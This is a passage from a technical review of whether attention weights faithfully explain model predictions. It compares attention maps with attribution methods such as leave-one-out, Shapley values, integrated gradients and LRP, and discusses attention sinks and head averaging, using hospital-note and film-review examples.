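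Wiegreffe and Pinter saw no problem with alternative explanations if an explanation only has to be plausible. If it is supposed to show how the model gets from input to output, they agreed that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement. They concluded that their results should worry anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), summarises the exchange similarly, saying that the weights don't provide a single faithful interpretation but the experiments don't prove that attention explains nothing.

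An explanation should state whether it gives one sufficient reason or every sufficient reason. Suppose a hospital note says "Denies chest pain. Here for a repeat prescription", and either sentence alone would make the model label it "not urgent". An attention map that highlights "Denies" identifies a real reason for the label, but a nurse would be wrong to conclude that the label would change without that word.

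The film review is probably a different case, because "was" is hardly a second good reason for calling a review negative. The BiLSTM may have put information from "waste" and other words into the vector at that position before the attention layer used it. If so, the map labels information from several words with only one of them, and accepting several explanations wouldn't solve that problem.

### Using input attribution instead

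Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. They observed that the goal in most papers in the debate was to find which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, usually so that a developer could understand the model. Input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, are designed to do this.

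"The Elephant in the Interpretability Room" (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) mainly argues that attention weights describe only one step of a model's computation, whereas most attribution methods follow the whole computation from the input tokens to the output. The paper also calls it odd that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as a standard could just use the gradients. Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention, because a gradient typically needs only one backward pass and a line of code beyond the single run of the model that attention needs.

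Bastings and Filippova did not recommend a particular attribution method and acknowledged problems with all of them. Deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word was important. Some methods have also given unreliable results, and a separate score for each token can't fully describe a model in which tokens interact. Bastings and Filippova accepted that attention might still be useful for other purposes, and cited an experiment in which attention trained on human explanations helped people finish a task faster.

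The case for attribution methods would be stronger if they agreed with one another. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared five of these methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the input with a neutral reference input, LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of the text, and Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity in two different ways. For the transformer, they used attention rollout to combine attention across layers. The table shows average values of Kendall's τ on IMDb reviews.

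| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |

In the BiLSTM, the attribution methods largely agreed with each other on these reviews, but not with attention. In the transformer, hardly any methods agreed, apart from pairs with closely related calculations, and attention agreed with DeepLIFT more than LIME did. Neely and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a low correlation doesn't show which of them is unfaithful.

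Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement between explanation methods. In one example, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words in a film review, including "technically", but the average correlation was only 0.01 because the order of the other words differed. The methods may agree more than the correlation suggests for someone who looks only at the three most strongly highlighted words.

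Instead of the agreement test, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, possibly together with other diagnostic tests. But asking people would measure only plausibility. It would be better to check each method's scores directly against the model's behaviour, with a random baseline.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Yadav and Subbian (2025) repeated some of these tests on a larger scale in *When Attention Fails*. They trained 1,000 versions of a recurrent model with attention on intensive-care data, changing only the random starting values. The models predicted whether patients would die and sorted them by severity. For the same patient, different versions often emphasised different measurements at different times.

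Wiegreffe and Pinter had made the same kind of comparison with eight models. Yadav and Subbian used 1,000, which let them show much more thoroughly that a clinician shouldn't read one model's map as a fact about the patient. The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and each map could be accurate for its own model. The data were series of clinical measurements, so the amount of variation may differ for text.

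In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), the same researchers report that other methods, based on gradients, on hiding parts of the input or on shuffling it, also often struggle when a patient's condition changes over time. Attention can still be useful as part of an explanation method. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues found that a method that weights attention by gradients was among the most faithful on three hospital prediction tasks.

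In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested attention in models that generate text (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models), focusing on function tokens such as "the", "of" and commas. Earlier research had suggested that these tokens help a model use the preceding text. If this help depends on the attention they receive, increasing that attention should improve the model's predictions.

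Researchers increased attention to function tokens by adding a constant to each one's score before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With a constant of 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by between 16% and 24%. In OPT-1.3B, for example, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant performance gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, and the researchers put the net effect at about zero. The larger Llama model got worse by as much as 5 points, although this result comes from only two runs.

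Adding new function tokens had a clearer effect than increasing attention to existing ones. Dangal and Shakya found that inserting commas between clauses hurt predictions less than inserting random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, and the random words lowered it by 0.029. They concluded that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, and that the amount of attention these tokens receive matters little. However, the random words also went into random positions, which could explain some of the difference.

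Dangal and Shakya also argue, less convincingly, that the rate at which attention declines with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves earlier facts. But in their own results, attention declined least in OPT-1.3B, which also retrieved facts best at 80 tokens (84% of trials, against 58.5% for the smaller Llama model). GPT-2 had the steepest decline of the three and the worst retrieval. These results are consistent with a connection, though three models are too few to establish one.

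The experiment also has important limits. The largest model had 3.21 billion parameters, and none had the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where they also found no benefit, the added constant may not have shifted much attention. They changed every head at once, so the effects of the other heads could have hidden a benefit from a few.

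### What the evidence supports for each kind of model

For single-layer classifiers with a recurrent encoder, the critics showed that a large weight on a word is not enough to show that the word drove the prediction. The correlation results, removal tests and trained adversaries all support this. The defenders showed that the weights are far from arbitrary, and that a map should be taken more seriously when the model needs its attention layer. In classifiers that keep each word's vector separate, attention weights can rank the words by importance reasonably well.

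Whether attention weights explain a model's reasoning also depends on the task. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes research by Vashishth and colleagues on models that read a single text, as most sentiment classifiers do. In these models, the attention layer works much like a gate that scales each vector up or down, and the weights don't explain the model's reasoning. Attention is more important in tasks with two texts, such as translation, where Bastings and Filippova note that making the weights equal substantially reduces performance. Results from film reviews may therefore not carry over to these tasks.

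Developers can also make a classifier's attention more faithful. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a recurrent model to detect how one person or thing in a sentence regards another. At first, its attention often missed the words that conveyed the sentiment. When they trained the attention to match words that people had marked as reasons, performance rose by 4 to 8 points. The attention also better identified the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. This second result is the evidence of faithfulness, since a match with human reasons shows only plausibility.

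The early experiments show much less about transformers. A transformer has many heads and layers, and its running vectors carry information past each attention layer, so nothing in it corresponds exactly to the single weighted average in the classifiers. Bibal and colleagues found only a few studies of attention as an explanation in models with several heads. Two of these found heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This supports using attention maps to describe what a head generally does, but not to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

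Experiments that change the attention and observe the output give more direct evidence about transformers. The results of Dangal and Shakya fit the earlier experiments by Zeng and colleagues and by Nguyen and Salim, in which changing attention often had little effect on accuracy. In transformers too, therefore, attention can change without much change in the output. But one of Nguyen and Salim's models improved substantially, so attention sometimes has a causal role, and whether it does depends on the model, the heads and the input.

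## Why a heavily attended word may not matter

A transformer can give a word a large attention weight and still make little use of it. This can happen for several reasons, and a practitioner can check for each. Most of the checks require the model's internal vectors, so they work on openly available models but usually not on those offered only through a company's interface.

### A large weight on a short vector

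A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so the token's contribution depends on the length of the vector as well as the weight. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to the full stop in a hospital note and 0.10 to "denies", and their value vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 5. The full stop then contributes a vector of length 0.045, while "denies" contributes one of length 0.5, about eleven times as long. The attention map would still show the full stop as dark and "denies" as almost white.

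Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed norm-weighted attention, which replaces each weight with the length of the weighted vector:

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and xⱼ is the head's input vector at *j*. The function *f* applies the head's value matrix and then its final matrix, which can change the vector's length.

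A word's contribution to an attention head's output depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight. "Attention Is Not Only a Weight" measured both in BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths of the vectors typically varied by about 22% of their average. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token, which marks the end of each passage, received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller on average. A map of raw weights can therefore overstate the contribution of common words.

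A practitioner can draw both maps for the same head and query position. If the darkest word differs between them, the raw map is a poor guide to what the head copied.

Norm-weighted attention is only a partial repair, because it ignores the direction of the vectors, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the calculation:

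cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

In this formula, vⱼ is the value vector after the final matrix and oᵢ is the head's output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contribution weights for one query sum to 1, but some can be negative. For example, if two tokens contribute weighted vectors of (1, 0) and (−0.4, 0), the output is (0.6, 0). Norm-weighted attention gives the tokens 1 and 0.4, while their contribution weights are 1.67 and −0.67. The negative weight shows that the second token's vector cancels part of the first's.

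Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared these measures by zeroing the value vectors of the tokens each measure ranked highest in four language models and recording how much worse the models predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best at every removal rate, and raw attention was the least accurate. The main test left attention sinks in place, so its results apply only to ordinary tokens. These measures also describe only what attention adds to the running vector, and later layers may not use that addition.

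### Attention sinks and heads that do nothing

Attention sinks are tokens that draw very high attention but carry little meaning, and they are extremely common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites earlier research showing that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads.

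The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so during training the model learns to send any spare weight to a sink, a position whose value vector is close to zero. This lets the head add almost nothing to the running vector.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink with a zero value vector works like a volume control:

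head output = (1 − sink weight) × weighted average of the other value vectors

If the sink takes 0.9 of the weight, the head's output is a tenth of the size it would be without the sink. A higher sink weight therefore means the head is less active for this query.

Hiding the sink and rescaling the other weights removes this information. In the example above, a word's weight would rise from 0.06 to 0.6, and the map would show a strong focus on that word even though the head wrote very little. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies exclude special tokens such as separators, and cautions against this if the model relies on them. Reporting the sink's weight next to the map is safer.

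To test whether sinks are empty, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero and ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on nine benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's average score barely changed, from 70.36 to 70.38, when they did this only in heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention on average. When they did it in every head, the score fell to 64.10, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 75.42% to 50.27%. They call the effect of zeroing it in every head negligible, which is fair for Qwen3-14B, whose average fell by about one point, but not for Qwen3-8B. The first token can evidently be an empty sink in some heads and carry useful information in others.

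Deleting the first token from the input is a different test, because it also removes the place where heads put their spare attention. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this deletion can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on the token, even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the token's meaning mattered.

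Checking only the first token can miss other sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found sinks in DeepSeek-14B that emerged only in the middle layers, at positions as late as 1,120 and 2,768. These secondary sinks usually fall on uninformative tokens, and some models don't have them. In DeepSeek-V4, as in gpt-oss, the first token can still draw substantial attention despite a learned term in the softmax. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for positions with a high attention weight and a short value vector.

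### Sinks that pass on information

A dark stripe down an attention map shows that nearly every position attends to the same token, called an attention sink. The stripe can appear whether the sink suppresses the head's update or broadcasts a vector to all the positions that attend to it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish the two cases by the length of the sink's value vector and the rank of the head's update.

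If a head puts almost all its attention on one position and still outputs almost nothing, that position's value vector must be close to zero, because the other positions have too little weight to cancel a long vector. Suppose that position gets at least 0.95 of the weight, the output has length at most 0.01, and every value vector has length at most 5. Then the length of its value vector is at most (0.01 + 0.05 × 5) / 0.95, or about 0.27.

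A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and every position that attends to it receives nearly the same vector. A matrix with these updates as its rows has rank close to 1, meaning each row is roughly a multiple of a single vector.

Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on artificial tasks that required one computation or the other. In the suppression task, the model learned a sink with a value vector about 125 times shorter than the ordinary ones. Zeroing that vector changed almost nothing, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500. Attention to the sink could have had a large effect, but the sink's own value vector was too short to contribute much. In the broadcast task, replacing the sink's value vector in the second layer with one from another sequence made the model send out mostly the other sequence's content.

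The researchers then found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large pretrained image model. The suppressing sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The broadcasting sinks were in deeper layers. Interventions on pretrained models supported the distinction:

- **Suppressing sinks:** Zeroing the value vector, or swapping in the same head's sink value from another image, had little effect. Inserting an ordinary value vector or blocking attention to the sink was much more disruptive.
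- **Broadcasting sinks:** Zeroing the value vector or blocking attention to the sink changed the model's final vectors substantially. Swapping in the sink value from another image changed them much less than inserting an ordinary value vector.

The last result suggests that the broadcast vector was largely the same for every image. A sink can therefore affect the output without carrying much information about the particular input.

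All the pretrained models in these tests were vision transformers, in which every position can use information from every other. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the first token can't use information from the text after it. Its value vector is therefore the same for every text that starts with that token, so it can pass only a constant to later positions. Attention sinks at later positions can carry information about the text.

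Experiments on language models have carried out parts of the same test. The zeroing experiment by Fu and colleagues supports the suppression account for heads with very strong sinks. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) reports evidence of broadcasting in a head with two sinks in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium. Positions that attended to the same sink picked up a shared component, and the resulting groups were still visible in layer 17. This shows that the information persisted, but not that the model used it for a particular answer.

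Other results suggest that not every sink is empty. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes text, audio and video. Two of the heads had nearly equal sink scores, 0.76 and 0.78. Removing one raised accuracy on two sets of questions by a combined 1.4 points, while removing the other lowered it by 3.9. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the value vectors of sinks tend to point against those of other tokens. On their account, a sink can cancel the small contributions of many weakly attended tokens.

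Sinks may also help detect errors. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) used the strongest sink scores in each head to train a classifier to detect false or unsupported answers. The classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors. The researchers stress that this correlation doesn't show that the sinks cause the errors.

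None of these language-model studies combines the value lengths, update ranks and value swaps that Fesser and colleagues used. A practitioner who finds a dark stripe can first compare the sink's value vector with the others in the same head, then zero it and see whether the output changes. For sinks after the first token, swapping in a sink value from another text can also show whether the content matters. The one-fifth threshold comes from image models and may need adjusting.

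### A position is not a word

Earlier layers mix information between positions, so the model could be using "denies" through its attention to "pain", even if "denies" itself is barely shaded on the attention map.

Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation can act as an attention sink, drawing a lot of attention, while also gathering information from the tokens before it. A heavily attended comma may therefore represent the whole preceding clause. According to *A Primer in BERTology*, BERT keeps some information about sentence structure in the special token it uses for classification, so the attention between ordinary words can't show all of it.

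*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much each attention block mixes information between positions in BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. When the analysis counted only attention, 84% to 97% of a position's new vector came from other positions. The average fell to 16–19% when the analysis also included the position's existing vector and the normalisation step, which rescales vectors.

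Even this modest mixing adds up over many layers. As a crude illustration, if each layer replaced 16% of a vector's content, about half of the original would remain after four layers and an eighth after twelve. Real layers don't replace content so evenly, and the feed-forward networks also change the vectors. But the calculation shows why labeling a vector with its original word becomes less reliable in deeper layers.

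To check whether a darkly shaded position carries information from an earlier word, a practitioner can change that word and see whether the value vector at the position changes in the layer shown. In the hospital note, they could replace "denies" with "reports" and compare the value vectors at "pain". Replacing an unrelated earlier word gives a baseline. If replacing "denies" changes the vector much more than the baseline replacement does, the shade on "pain" partly reflects "denies". The explanation should then refer to "the position of 'pain' in layer 20", for example, because "the word 'pain'" would be misleading.

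### No shade for evidence against the output

Attention weights are never negative, so a map uses the same shading for a word that supported the output and a word that counted against it. If a model labels a note "not urgent" despite the phrase "severe bleeding", the map may shade the phrase dark because it counted heavily toward "urgent". A nurse could easily misread the phrase as a reason for "not urgent".

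Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input token or image region with the largest explanation score and measured how the model's confidence in its original answer changed. Removing an input with a positive score should lower confidence. If confidence rose instead, the explanation had the direction of the effect wrong, which they called a violation. They averaged the results over three removal methods: deleting the token, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask. The table shows the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

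| Explanation score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of its gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of its gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × full gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With raw attention, the most heavily weighted input worked against the answer in 28% to 40% of cases. Multiplying by the gradient, which estimates whether more attention to the token would raise or lower the output, removed most of these cases. Norm-weighted attention was among the worst methods because attention weights and vector lengths are never negative, so their product can't show that a token worked against the answer. Raw attention often scored well on other faithfulness measures, so a method can find influential tokens and still mislead readers about whether those tokens support the answer. Most of the text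 models were small recurrent or convolutional classifiers, so the percentages may differ for today's language models.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show mathematically why an attention map doesn't reveal whether a token raises or lowers a model's output. They analysed a classifier with one multi-head attention layer and a final layer that turns the heads' outputs into a prediction. For a single head, a token's direct contribution is its attention weight times the score that the final layer assigns to its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a score of −2 contributes −1.2, but the map shows only the 0.6. If the score is zero, the token contributes nothing directly, whatever its weight.

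The exact formulas for gradients and for the attribution method LIME both include the final layer, which attention weights leave out. In one example, a sentiment classifier gave its highest attention to "popular", while none of the other methods ranked that word first. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that it counted against a positive rating. The formulas apply to a single layer, and more layers would add further steps that attention weights also ignore.

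Removing or replacing a dark word is the most direct way to check whether it counted for or against the output. If the output's probability rises, the word was probably evidence against it. The signs of contribution weights aren't enough to determine this, because they show only whether a token supported what the attention layer wrote, and later layers can turn that into evidence for or against the output.

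### Averages over heads and routes around attention

Averaging attention over heads can also mislead, because heads that attend to the same word can use it in opposite ways. Suppose two heads each give "denies" a weight of 0.8, but one uses it to raise the score for "not urgent" by 2 and the other to lower it by 2. The average map shows a weight of 0.8, even though the direct effects cancel out. Lopardo and colleagues also note that taking the mean weight over heads can produce a very different explanation from taking the maximum.

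An average also gives idle heads the same influence as active ones. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they zeroed the heads that each method selected. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

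The length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the most reliable sign of an inactive head, ranking among the three best methods for 13 of the 14 models. Looking only for heads that attend to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. Some heads spread their attention over several tokens with short value vectors, so their maps look active although their outputs are tiny.

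Before relying on an average, a practitioner should look at the separate heads and the lengths of their output vectors. If leaving out idle heads or using the maximum instead of the mean changes which word is darkest, the map depends heavily on how the heads are combined. A head that is idle for one note may also be active for the next.

Even a perfect summary of the heads would leave out the feed-forward networks and the content that the running vector carries past each attention layer. Attention rollout accounts for the carried content by assuming an equal split between old and new, but the 16% to 19% figures for BERT and RoBERTa suggest that much less than half of the content comes from other positions.

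Other parts of a model can also make up for uninformative attention. Lopardo and colleagues describe research in which a transformer reached a nearly optimal training loss with equal attention weights at every position. Its attention map would have given every word the same weight, whatever the text. Later layers sometimes compensate in the same way when a tester removes a head, which can make the head look less important than it was.

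A heavily attended word may matter little if the attention update is much shorter than the running vector it is added to, because the map then describes only a small change to that vector. But a small change can still determine the answer if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

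## Computing attribution scores to set beside the attention map

An attribution score can cover the whole path from an input token to the output, which an attention weight cannot. But attribution methods define a token's contribution differently, so they can give different scores for the same model and text.

Most of these methods also need a single number to explain. For the hospital note, that number could be the probability of "not urgent", or the model's score for "not urgent" minus its score for "urgent". The difference in scores is more useful to a nurse who wants to know why the model chose one label over the other.

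### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one token, runs the model again and records how much the output changed:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Here f(x) is the number to explain. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as the reference for other methods, because it depends only on how the model behaves, not on how programmers wrote the model. Leave-one-out needs no access to the model's internals. A 300-token note takes 301 runs, which is practical for one disputed decision but slow for a whole archive.

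Its main weakness is that it misses redundant evidence. In the earlier note, either of two sentences was enough for "not urgent", so each scores about 0 when deleted alone, although together they explain the label. The scores also depend on how a token is removed, for example whether it is deleted or replaced.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with redundancy by adding the tokens in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives:

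φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out token *i*, and f(S) is the output when the model is given only the tokens in S. The factor in front is the fraction of all token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before *i*. In the note with two sufficient sentences, each sentence gets half the credit.

The number of sets doubles with every token, so a text of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 of them. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values with less computation. Its best-known general version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Many of these partial texts are unlike anything in the model's training data, which can distort the scores.

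LIME also fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered texts:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if token *i* is present and 0 if absent, and the fitted φᵢ is the token's score. LIME gives more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original, but it sets those weights by convention. As Fan and colleagues explain, Kernel SHAP fits the same equation with the weights that yield Shapley values. Both methods need only the model's outputs. Their scores can change from one random sample of texts to the next, and a linear model can't represent how words change each other's meaning.

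### Integrated gradients

A gradient can miss an important input if the output has already levelled off, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so a gradient score gives the input no credit for the rise.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

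IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real text. For a language model, the xᵢ are the numbers in the token vectors, and adding up the scores within a token's vector gives that token's score. The scores for all tokens sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over several steps and computes a gradient at each one. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the measured difference and using more steps if they don't. The method needs access to the model's weights to compute the gradients.

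The choice of baseline is the main weakness of integrated gradients. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used vectors of zeros, and acknowledged that these don't correspond to any real text. Other researchers use the vector of an end-of-text token. The straight line between the baseline and the text also passes through mixtures of the two that no sequence of words could produce.

Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients don't remove this problem. Researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that it is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of properties that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. But such proofs take the baseline as given and don't show that the scores predict what a model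 would do without a particular word.

Newer gradient methods may do better on language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested their methods on six models and two datasets by removing tokens. Two versions significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

### The phrase "not bad" under three methods

Suppose a sentiment model scores "bad" at −2, "not" at 0, "not bad" at +1 and an empty text at 0. Three methods divide the credit as follows.

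| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Shapley values | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

In leave-one-out, deleting "not" leaves "bad" and lowers the score from +1 to −2, a difference of 3. Deleting "bad" leaves "not" and lowers the score from +1 to 0, a difference of 1.

Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "bad" then adds 1. If "bad" comes first, it adds −2 and "not" then adds 3. The averages are +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad".

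Integrated gradients requires a function that is also defined between "word absent" and "word present". Let *n* and *b* be 1 when "not" and "bad" are present and 0 when they are absent. The function F = −2b + 3nb reproduces all four scores. Its gradient is 3b for "not" and −2 + 3n for "bad". Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), *n* and *b* both average 0.5, so the attribution scores are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for "not" and −2 + 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 for "bad".

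The methods disagree about whether "bad" raised or lowered the score, but both are correct because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a word from this phrase, and deleting "bad" would lower the score. Shapley values divide the total credit among the words, and they also take into account how much "bad" lowers the score when "not" is missing. Leave-one-out is therefore the method for checking whether the hospital's model would have changed its label without "denies". Shapley values are more suitable when the words' shares need to add up to the result. The leave-one-out scores sum to 4 because each word gets full credit for the combined effect of "not" and "bad".

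The baseline can change the scores just as much. If integrated gradients starts from the text "bad" instead of an empty text, only "not" changes, so "not" gets +3 and "bad" gets 0. Anyone reporting such scores has to state the baseline, because otherwise a reader can't tell what a score of 0 means.

LIME's scores also depend on how it weights the texts. If it weights all four equally, the scores are +1.5 and −0.5, but its linear model predicts 0.25 for "not bad", while the real model gives 1. If the weight instead halves with each missing word, the scores become +2 and 0.

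Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because the two words interact through a simple product, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" which result is better.

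### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the tokens. In an ordinary linear layer, the rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input *i* contributed to unit *j*, and Rⱼ is the relevance that unit *j* has already received. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. LRP takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, but it needs the model's weights and a rule for each kind of layer.

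Attention needs a special rule, because its output is a product of attention weights and value vectors. You et al. compare two versions of this rule. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP sends half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

The weakness of splitting products in half is that the scores depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. You et al. use the example x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24 in any order. If the model first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the inputs receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives every input a score of 24 in both cases.

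Writing the same function differently can also change the sign of a score. Splitting the product equally between its factors gives "bad" a score of −0.5 when the sentiment function is written as −2b + 3nb, but +0.5 when it is written as b × (3n − 2).

You et al. compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP in BERT on film reviews. CP-LRP's scores matched leave-one-out scores more closely, but AttnLRP did better in tests that remove or insert many words in order of their scores. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the test.

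*Every Component Is a Lookup* also passes credit backwards, but needs only a single run and no gradients. Its scores can be negative, so they can show which tokens counted against a prediction. The researchers tested it on short texts that name two people and break off as one gives something to the other, so the correct next word is the recipient's name. In GPT-2 small, the earlier mention of that name received the highest score on 97% of prompts. This is encouraging, but one narrow task doesn't show that the method would work on a hospital note.

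### Attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention

Two methods build attribution scores from the attention maps themselves. Attention rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers:

R⁽ˡ⁾ = ½ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

A⁽ˡ⁾ is the grid of attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over heads. I is the grid in which every position keeps its own content. The calculation starts with I at the input, and the scores are the last position's row in the final grid. Rollout needs only the attention weights from a single run.

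Rollout ignores the value vectors and feed-forward networks, and its formula doesn't include the model's output. It would therefore give identical scores for "not urgent" and "urgent", so it can't explain why the model preferred one to the other.

Gradient-weighted attention, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021, brings the output in. In its simpler form, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero, and averages over heads:

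Ā⁽ˡ⁾ = average over heads of max(0, A⁽ˡ⁾ × ∂F/∂A⁽ˡ⁾)

R⁽ˡ⁾ = R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Ā⁽ˡ⁾ R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

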